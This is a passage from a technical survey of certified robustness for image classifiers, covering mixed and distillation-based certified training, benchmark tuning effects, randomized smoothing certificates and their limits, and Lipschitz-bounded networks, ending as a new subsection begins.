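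De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if it rises continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as α goes from 0 to 1. SABR's loss is also expressive, with the size of its box acting as α. The true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial and IBP losses, so for any one image, some value of α makes an expressive loss equal to it. That value is unknown, differs between images and changes during training, so researchers choose one α for the whole dataset by trial and error.

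The best value of α varies widely. De Palma's 2026 networks use α = 0.01 for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.003 on TinyImageNet at 1/255, and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At the two smaller radii, the adversarial part of the loss therefore gets most of the weight. The IBP part can still have a strong effect, because interval bounds are usually very loose on a network trained mainly against attacks, which makes the IBP loss high.

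Melis and colleagues varied the same weight in their own loss on TinyImageNet, using eight values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. CRA also rose at first, because the network made fewer errors and the verifier could still certify its robustness. Below a certain value, CRA dropped sharply because the verifier could no longer prove the robustness of networks that still withstood attacks.

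Mixed losses depend on a strong verifier, especially at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its published settings, and CROWN without branching certified only 46.29% of the images. The original SABR paper had reported 62.84% using branch and bound. The figures come from separate training runs, but runs usually differ by far less than 16 points. At 8/255 the corresponding figures were 34.47% and 35.13%, so branching added almost nothing.

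### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 aim to give certifiable networks some of the higher accuracy of adversarially trained ones. Both use knowledge distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to imitate an already trained one, the teacher. The teacher is adversarially trained and has the same seven-layer architecture as the student.

CC-Dist, De Palma's method, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's features over the ball. A network's features here are the values just before its last linear layer. The exact worst case takes too much computation to find, so CC-Dist uses the same mixture as CC-IBP, with weight 1 − α on the student's features at the adversarial point and weight α on their interval bounds.

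De Palma trained each network six times and compared the averages with those for CC-IBP alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and certified robust accuracy (CRA) by 0.9. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 2.6 and 1.2 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but the 0.2-point change in CRA was well within the variation between runs.

The verifier could not certify most of the teachers' predictions. On the first 500 test images, it certified 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255. The TinyImageNet teacher reached 17.4%, possibly because its training included a heavier penalty on the weights and the radius is only 1/255. A more accurate teacher did not necessarily help. When De Palma used a residual network as the TinyImageNet teacher, its clean accuracy was nearly 4 points higher than the usual teacher's, but the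 student's clean accuracy fell by 1 point and its CRA by 1.3 points.

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, compares the predictions of the two networks instead of their features. Its loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL( P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv) ) + α · L_IBP

where P is the list of probabilities that a network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one such list differs from another. The student learns to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The interval bounds enter only through the second term.

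In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for that lead. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and a rival 0.1, the first term is lowest when the student's lead over that rival is ln 7, or about 1.95. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

The student has to be trained on attacked images for the teacher's robustness to transfer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues trained students without the IBP term. A student that matched the teacher only on clean images had 89.89% clean accuracy but 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. When the student's predictions on attacked images were trained to match the teacher's predictions on the clean versions, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.62%.

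Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist, using the same teacher, software and verifier. CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy in all three cases, by 1.7 points on average, and AD-CERT had higher CRA, by 3.5 points. But both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. At 2/255, CC-Dist reached a CRA of 59.80% in this comparison, nearly 5 points below the 64.60% that De Palma reports for it. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap.

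### Results for ReLU networks

The table gives clean accuracy and CRA, in percent, for networks with the same basic seven-layer design. The year is when each method was introduced. The AD-CERT row comes from Melis and colleagues, and the CC-IBP and CC-Dist rows come from De Palma. The other rows are CTBENCH results as Melis and colleagues or Kaulen and colleagues quote them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | CRA | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | CRA | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | CRA |
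|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 26.77 | 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP (2019) | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 28.44 | 22.14 |
| SABR (2022) | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 30.58 | 20.96 |
| TAPS or STAPS (2023) | 77.05 | 64.21 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 30.63 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP (2023) | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 35.97 | 27.73 |
| CC-IBP (2023) | 79.51 | 63.50 | 54.46 | 35.42 | 41.28 | 26.53 |
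| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 | 43.78 | 27.88 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

The CROWN-IBP entry at 2/255 is uncertain. Kaulen and colleagues quote a CRA of 57.11% from CTBENCH, while De Palma quotes 53.97%, the figure Kaulen and colleagues also give for the original CROWN-IBP paper.

Mixed losses clearly improved results at the two small radii. From IBP to AD-CERT, CRA rose by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 8.4 points on TinyImageNet, and clean accuracy rose by even more. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came with SABR in 2022, and the methods since then differ by less than 2 points.

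At 8/255, CRA has hardly moved. AD-CERT's CRA is 0.56 points above IBP's, about one standard error for a test set of 10,000 images. The newest methods raised clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant, has a CRA of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84% there.

On ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels, CRA at 1/255 more than doubled, from 6.13% for the network of Gowal and colleagues to 13.96% for CC-Dist. Clean accuracy rose from 15.96% to 28.17%. The CC-Dist network still misclassifies more than 70% of the unperturbed images, and these errors account for most of the gap between its CRA and 100%.

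### Under-tuned baselines

Certified training has many settings, such as the learning rate, how long ε grows during training, the strength of the penalty on the weights, and α. A new method looks better than it is if its designers tune these settings carefully and compare it with older results that were tuned less carefully. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to test how much this had mattered. They used one library to train all the methods, with comparable schedules and verifiers, and tuned each method systematically.

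Almost every method did better in CTBENCH than in its published results, often by as much as the improvement claimed for a new algorithm. The older methods gained more, so the advantage of the newer ones shrank. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the published CRA of SABR was 10.0 points above that of IBP as improved by Shi and colleagues, but in CTBENCH the difference was 7.6 points. On TinyImageNet it fell from 2.6 points to 1.1. Mao and colleagues also found that certified networks trained by different methods misclassify many of the same images.

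Kaulen and colleagues argue that CTBENCH still compares single points on the trade-off between clean accuracy and CRA. CTBENCH tuned for CRA, which sometimes lowered clean accuracy. For example, SABR's clean accuracy at 2/255 is 77.86% in CTBENCH and 79.24% in the original paper. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front. Among the networks they found, these are the ones that no other network beats on one measure without being worse on the other.

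For each method and test set, an automatic search trained up to 300 networks, using past results to choose the next settings. Fast verifiers guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then checked selected networks from the front with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The final checks for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, although a limit of 100 seconds would have given the same front in 208 hours.

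The table shows one network per method from these fronts, which Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with the CTBENCH result.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | CRA | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | CRA | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 | 32.12 | 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 | 64.44 | 56.06 | 34.26 | 42.10 | 27.42 |
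| MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

Tuning alone raised SABR's CRA on TinyImageNet by 6.5 points over the CTBENCH figure and its clean accuracy by 11.5 points. MTL-IBP reached a CRA of 30.67% on the same dataset, 2.5 points above AD-CERT, with almost the same clean accuracy. Better tuning of a 2023 method therefore gave a higher CRA on this dataset than either distillation method had. Distillation might still help on top of better settings, since neither CC-Dist nor AD-CERT was tuned with the same search.

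Earlier researchers had dropped some of the useful training settings. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, controlled by κ, proved important, although later work had treated it as unnecessary. Training at a larger radius than the test radius also mattered in several cases, as Gowal and colleagues had already recommended.

At 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the combined front, and their results were close throughout. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified accuracy at large radii has improved only marginally since IBP training began. They treat differences under half a point as insignificant because repeated runs with the same settings varied by up to that much. By this standard, most of the CRA differences at 8/255 in the first table are too small to rank the methods.

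The figures in both tables are probably also somewhat too high. Researchers in this area commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. De Palma did so for CC-Dist, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Part of the loss may come from training on fewer images, if the final training also left out that fifth. Choosing settings on the test images doesn't invalidate the certificates for those images, but the network's CRA on new images is likely to be lower than the reported figure.

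## Randomized smoothing, from 2019

The verifiers described so far follow a perturbation through every layer of a network, and become slower and less precise as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on each copy, and returns the label the network gives most often. The certificate depends only on how often the network gives that label, so the network can have any size or structure.

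The idea came from differential privacy, a way to compute statistics from a database without revealing much about any single record. A private computation adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They inserted a layer of noise into a network and averaged its scores over many runs. For any two images x and x′ within a chosen distance, the noise guarantees that

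P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + γ

where A is the noisy network, S is any set of outputs, and β and γ are small numbers that depend on the amount of noise. If the average score of the top class is more than e^(2β) times the runner-up's score plus (1 + e^β)γ, no perturbation within that distance can change the label. Lecuyer and colleagues applied the method to Google's Inception network on ImageNet, and describe it as the first certified defence to work at that scale.

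An earlier bound for randomized smoothing was loose. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible bound for Gaussian noise, and most later work uses their version of randomized smoothing.

### The certified radius

The method starts from a base classifier f, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

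g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Every pixel value receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label at every point within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula remains valid with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. Since pB cannot exceed 1 − pA, a simpler certificate uses only pA:

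R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The formula that Cohen and colleagues derive from the privacy argument gives only about 0.20 for the same values.

The simpler certificate gives a smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. At σ = 0.5, if pA is 0.9 and the runner-up gets 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.73 instead of 0.64. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can also certify an image when pA is below one half, which the simpler one cannot do. For example, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2 give a radius of 0.18 at the same σ.

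### Why the theorem holds

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies A. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts every noisy copy by δ. The proof derives the lowest share of copies that f could label A after the shift, given only that the share was 90% before.

In the worst case, f assigns class B to the 10% of the original cloud that gains the most probability from the shift. The density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original grows exponentially in the direction of δ, so these are the points furthest in that direction. The worst base classifier is therefore a linear one, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, implies that no other base classifier with the same 90% share can do worse. For this linear classifier, the share of A after the shift is

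Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

With pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 can lower the share from 90% to no less than 61%. A shift of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, so the certificate ends there. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove the same radius another way in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, by bounding how fast the smoothed probabilities can change.

The certificate is exact for a two-class linear classifier. The earlier two-pixel example had a score of 2.5 and weights of length 5, so its true radius was 0.5. Under noise, its score has a standard deviation of 5σ. With σ = 0.5, pA is Φ(2.5/2.5) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

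Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from pA and pB alone. But the true radius of a particular network can be far larger. For example, suppose a one-pixel classifier returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else, and is smoothed with σ = 1. At 0, A has a probability of 54% under the noise, which certifies a radius of about 0.1. But the probability of B never exceeds 46%, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

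### The sampling procedure

For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running the network on random noisy copies, as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it gives the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.001.
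4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the bound in place of pA. Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound on pA is about 0.897. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.63, close to the 0.64 that a pA of exactly 0.9 would give.

Sample size matters much more when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), because a few other votes might have appeared in a larger sample. This caps the radius for each sample size, as the table shows for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

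| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

With 100,000 copies the cap is about 3.8σ at any noise level. A cap of 5σ would require about 24 million copies per image.

### What a probabilistic certificate promises

For any image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate, meaning a label and radius that do not hold. This chance comes from the random noise, not the choice of image, so the bound also applies to an image that an attacker has selected.

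CRA for a smoothed classifier is therefore an estimate. Cohen and colleagues report the share of test images for which the procedure returns the correct label and a large enough radius, and call it approximate certified accuracy. They also derive a correction that turns this share into a lower bound on the true share. The correction lowers 49% on 500 images to 48.0%, with 99.9% confidence, and 43% on 10,000 images to 42.8%. This uncertainty is smaller than the sampling error from using 500 test images, which is about 2 points.

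The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network f, so anyone who relies on it must classify images by the noisy vote. Classification needs far fewer noisy copies of each image than certification does. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right on 65% of the test images. It abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

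An attacker can also exploit abstention in a way that CRA does not measure. A perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius cannot change the winner of the exact vote, but it can make the vote so close that the classifier usually abstains.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained residual networks on noisy images, using 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. The first table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images certified at each ℓ2 radius. The column for radius 0 gives the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy.

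| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The ImageNet figures come from 500 images at full resolution.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
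| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The zeros come from the sampling cap. At σ = 0.25, for example, the method cannot certify a radius above 0.95, so CRA at radius 1.0 is zero however robust the classifier is.

At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet at full resolution. On CIFAR-10, smoothing reached a higher CRA than the convex relaxation of Wong and colleagues at all but the smallest ℓ2 radii, using the same small residual network, and a larger network widened the lead. Cohen and colleagues attribute this lead to smoothing avoiding the over-regularization that Wong and colleagues had reported in their own networks.

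Errors on clean images still account for much of the loss. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, certified robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 43%. Of the 57 points lost, 34 come from images that the smoothed classifier fails to label correctly even without an attack.

### Choosing the amount of noise

A one-pixel example shows why no single noise level works well for every radius. Suppose class A occupies the values from −1 to 1, the base classifier is always right, and the image lies at 0. The certificates below are based on 100,000 noisy copies, with class A receiving the expected number of votes.

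| σ | Votes for A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none |

The true distance to the boundary is 1. When σ is small, the vote is unanimous and the sampling cap limits the radius. When σ is large, many noisy copies fall outside the region of class A. At σ = 1.5 most of them do, so the smoothed classifier gives the wrong label even though the base classifier makes no mistakes.

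*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies this shrinking of a class's region. For a bounded region, the largest radius that any σ can certify falls as the number of dimensions grows. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius rose with σ until σ was between 0.5 and 1.0, then fell.

Noise also destroys the content of an image. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, while the certified radius at pA = 0.9 is only 0.64. A network trained only on clean photographs usually misclassifies such noisy images. The theorem still holds, but pA is low, so the certificates are small or absent.

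Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base classifier with the same noise level σ that they used for certification. Training with other noise levels gave a lower CRA, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much. This weakens one of smoothing's main attractions, because few existing networks can be certified well without retraining.

### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

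The theorem reduces certification to accuracy on noisy images, so a better base classifier gives larger certificates with the same procedure. Salman and Yang improved the base classifier with a form of adversarial training called SmoothAdv.

The attack has to target the smoothed classifier. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the true class. SmoothAdv uses PGD to find the perturbed image x′ that maximizes

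−log E[ F_y(x′ + η) ]

where the average over the noise η comes before the logarithm. An earlier attack averaged the losses instead, E[ −log F_y(x′ + η) ], and was not effective. An example with two noisy copies shows the difference. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.001 on the other, the average probability is 0.45 and the SmoothAdv loss is 0.80. The average of the two losses is 3.5, almost all of it from the second copy. Making that copy even worse raises the average loss but hardly affects the smoothed probability.

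Salman and colleagues estimate the average from one to eight noisy copies, then train the network on noisy versions of the perturbed image. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower CRA because it does not target the vote.

On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised CRA from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at radius 2, and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. The CIFAR-10 results appear below, along with later results from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which compared several training methods. Each entry is the best CRA at that radius over all the noise levels tested.

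| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 22 | 7 |
| Gaussian noise (Sun and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 6.0 |
| SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) | 73 | 58 | 38 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv with extra training data | 81 | 63 | 37 | 18 |
| CAT-RS (2023) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 19.3 |
| Training on easy images (Sun and colleagues) | 69.1 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 20.6 |

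Part of SmoothAdv's original advantage came from a weak baseline. Sun and colleagues used four noisy copies of each image in Gaussian training and reached 50.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, which cuts SmoothAdv's lead at that radius from 15 points to 8. The gain at larger radii is much harder to explain this way.

Without extra data, the later methods added little to SmoothAdv's CRA. At radius 0.5, the best figure rose from 58% in 2019 to 59.3% in 2024. Salman and colleagues chose the best of many trained networks for each radius, which favours their row, but progress was slow even allowing for that. Extra data helped at small radii and made almost no difference at radius 1 or above.

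### Removing the noise first

Another way to handle noisy images is to clean them before classification. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier and treats the two together as the base classifier. The theorem applies because it assumes nothing about f. The denoiser's ability to restore the image limited the results.

Diffusion models suit this step because these image generators are already trained to remove Gaussian noise, the kind that smoothing adds. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), by Carlini and colleagues, combines such a model with a standard classifier. The paper reports a higher CRA than any earlier certified defence at ℓ2 radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

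The approach improves smoothing because it can use large networks trained on clean images without modification. The denoiser, rather than the classifier, then has to handle the noise. At high noise levels, it has to fill in details that the noise has erased, and a plausible reconstruction may belong to another class.

Later methods address the errors that remain after denoising. *DiffSmooth* (2023) cleans the image with a diffusion model and applies a second, local round of smoothing, so that slightly different reconstructions lead to the same label. It reports higher CRA than eight earlier methods. Denoised images also differ systematically from the clean photographs the classifier was trained on, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most difficult of these differences. It claims the best certified accuracy so far among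 methods that use diffusion denoisers.

Smoothing still gives much higher CRA than deterministic certificates at large ℓ2 radii. On ImageNet at radius 1, the best method in Sun and colleagues' comparison, which does not include diffusion denoisers, has a CRA of 44.0%. The largest LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues, from 2026, has 22.4%. However, LipNeXt's certificates do not depend on sampling, and each one takes a single pass through the network.

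### Converting the certificates to ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change all d pixel values at once and so have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.5:

- A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or 2.3/255.
- An ImageNet image at 224×224 has 150,528 values, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.5/388 = 0.0013, or 0.33/255. This is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel.

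The converted certificates can still be competitive at small radii. SmoothAdv's CRA of 58% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5 also holds at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. At that ℓ∞ radius, the best single network of Wong and colleagues had 53.89% in 2018, and the best ReLU network had 65.08% in 2026. Certifying ℓ∞ radius 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, where SmoothAdv has a CRA of about 24%, below the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues reached at 8/255 with interval bounds.

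On ImageNet, smoothing compares well with ReLU networks even though its converted radius is small. One smoothing method in Sun and colleagues' comparison has a CRA of 37.8% at ℓ2 radius 1.5, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99/255. The best ReLU network on ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels has a CRA of 13.96% at ℓ∞ radius 1/255. The image sizes differ, but the gap of almost 24 points suggests that being able to use large networks can outweigh the loss from conversion.

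### The dimension barriers

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms better. Three papers from 2020 showed that no choice of noise can remove the √d factor for ℓ∞ certificates of this type.

Yang and colleagues proved that, in high dimensions, a certificate based only on the vote shares cannot give useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above a constant divided by √d. Blum and colleagues showed that if the gap between the top two vote shares is fixed, guaranteeing an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier requires noise with a standard deviation of at least a constant times ε√d on almost every pixel. For a broad class of noise distributions that treat every pixel independently, Kumar and colleagues found that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, the rate that Gaussian noise already achieves.

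All three results assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares and must hold for every base classifier that could have produced them. They do not limit the true robustness of a smoothed network, which may be much greater than its certificate. A method that uses more information about the network, such as how its vote shares change near the image, could avoid these limits.

The effect on photographs depends on how much noise they can tolerate, which Cohen and colleagues argue grows with resolution. Suppose a classifier for large images first averages each 2×2 block of pixels and then applies a classifier for small images. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large image can tolerate twice the noise and has twice the certified ℓ2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the converted ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

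Higher resolution therefore need not worsen ℓ∞ certificates if σ rises with it, but it does not improve them either. Every image has a limit beyond which noise hides the object in it, and that limit, not the number of pixels alone, determines the ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

### Average certified radius

Because smoothing returns a radius for each image, researchers often summarize a classifier by its average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images and those without a certificate as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of CRA against radius, so it seems to combine the results at all radii in one number.

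Sun and colleagues showed that the average certified radius mainly rewards gains on images that are already easy, because the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) rises steeply as pA approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by 0.76, from 2.33 to 3.09. Raising pA from 0 to 0.78 on a misclassified image adds about the same amount, although that is a far larger improvement. An increase that leaves pA below one half adds nothing.

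An extreme case is a classifier that always returns the same class, like the earlier one that labelled every image "dog". Its votes are unanimous, so its certified radius on images of that class, and therefore its ACR, grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

The number of copies can also change which of two classifiers ranks higher. Sun and colleagues compare this constant classifier with one that has pA = 0.9 on every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1.

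| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, pA = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always stays ahead, even though it is wrong on half the images.

The same bias appears in real training methods. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has a higher ACR than Gaussian training (0.757 compared with 0.562) but lower clean accuracy (62.3% compared with 68.7%). To test whether attention to easy images could explain such gains, Sun and colleagues modified Gaussian training to discard hard images partway through, sample images with large certified radii more often, and search for noise that fooled the network on easy images. The resulting network had an ACR of 0.760, the highest in the comparison. On ImageNet, the same changes recovered 85% to 97% of the improvement other methods made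 over Gaussian training.

Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with their own models, and seven of them based the claim on ACR without improving CRA at every radius. The methods raised CRA at large radii, as the CIFAR-10 table shows, but often lowered it at small ones.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting either the best CRA across all noise levels at each radius or the full distribution of pA over the test images. CRA at a fixed radius avoids the bias because each image counts once, however large its certificate. Near the sampling cap, CRA still depends on the number of noisy copies.

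### The cost of certification

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At these rates, one graphics processor would need about 42 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set and 64 days for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which explains why they certified only 500 of the ImageNet images. Diffusion denoisers add to the computation because every pass must also run another large network.

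Some methods reduce the computation without invalidating the guarantee. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies, so a small sample is often enough to certify a moderate radius. Researchers have also developed tighter confidence intervals and procedures that use fewer copies for images with a clear result.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) takes the riskier approach of replacing the sampling itself with a separate model trained to predict the vote counts. For about a fifth of the test images, the predicted radius was larger than the one obtained by sampling, by 27% to 37% on average. Such predictions can be useful as quick estimates but do not certify robustness.

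Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, use a mathematical approximation instead of a trained predictor. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its features respond to small changes in the pixels.
2. Use this linear approximation to estimate the mean and spread of the class scores under noise.
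3. Convert the result into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw random samples from that distribution, count how often the top class wins, and compute a lower bound on pA and a radius as before.

Drawing from the Dirichlet distribution takes almost no computation compared with running the network on a noisy image. Lin and colleagues report that the computation per image fell by a factor of nearly ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4. They also report higher CRA than standard smoothing, without training the network on noise.

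These certificates require more caution than those of Cohen and colleagues. The confidence bound in step 4 covers the error from drawing a limited number of samples, but not the error from replacing the network's real votes with the Dirichlet distribution. Linear approximations are most accurate for small changes, and smoothing noise is large. If the approximation overestimates pA, the radius can be too large no matter how many samples one draws. Lin and colleagues justify the approximation theoretically, but the guarantee depends on whether their assumptions hold for the network being certified. CRAs from this method are therefore not directly comparable with those from sampling the network itself.

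## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, from 2021

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so it limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the scores. If the constant is known, one pass through the network is enough to check whether the top score's lead is too large for such a perturbation to erase. If it is, the label is certified. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method requires no sampling, and its guarantee is not probabilistic.

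When Szegedy's group described adversarial examples, it also bounded the Lipschitz constants of image classifiers and found the bounds very large. Such bounds became competitive as certificates once researchers trained networks to keep them small. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) used them to surpass the best earlier deterministic methods under the ℓ2 norm.

### From a margin to a radius

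Suppose the function f that maps an image to its list of scores is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

The label changes only if some rival's score overtakes that of the predicted class. If the list of scores moves by a distance r, the lead over a rival shrinks most when one score falls by r/√2 and the other rises by r/√2, which costs √2 · r. A perturbation δ can therefore reduce the lead by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, and the label cannot change within

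R = margin / (L√2)

For a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.3/1.414, or about 0.21. That is enough to certify a prediction at radius 36/255 (0.14) but not at 72/255 (0.28). The three usual CIFAR-10 radii require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why an ordinary network gains nothing

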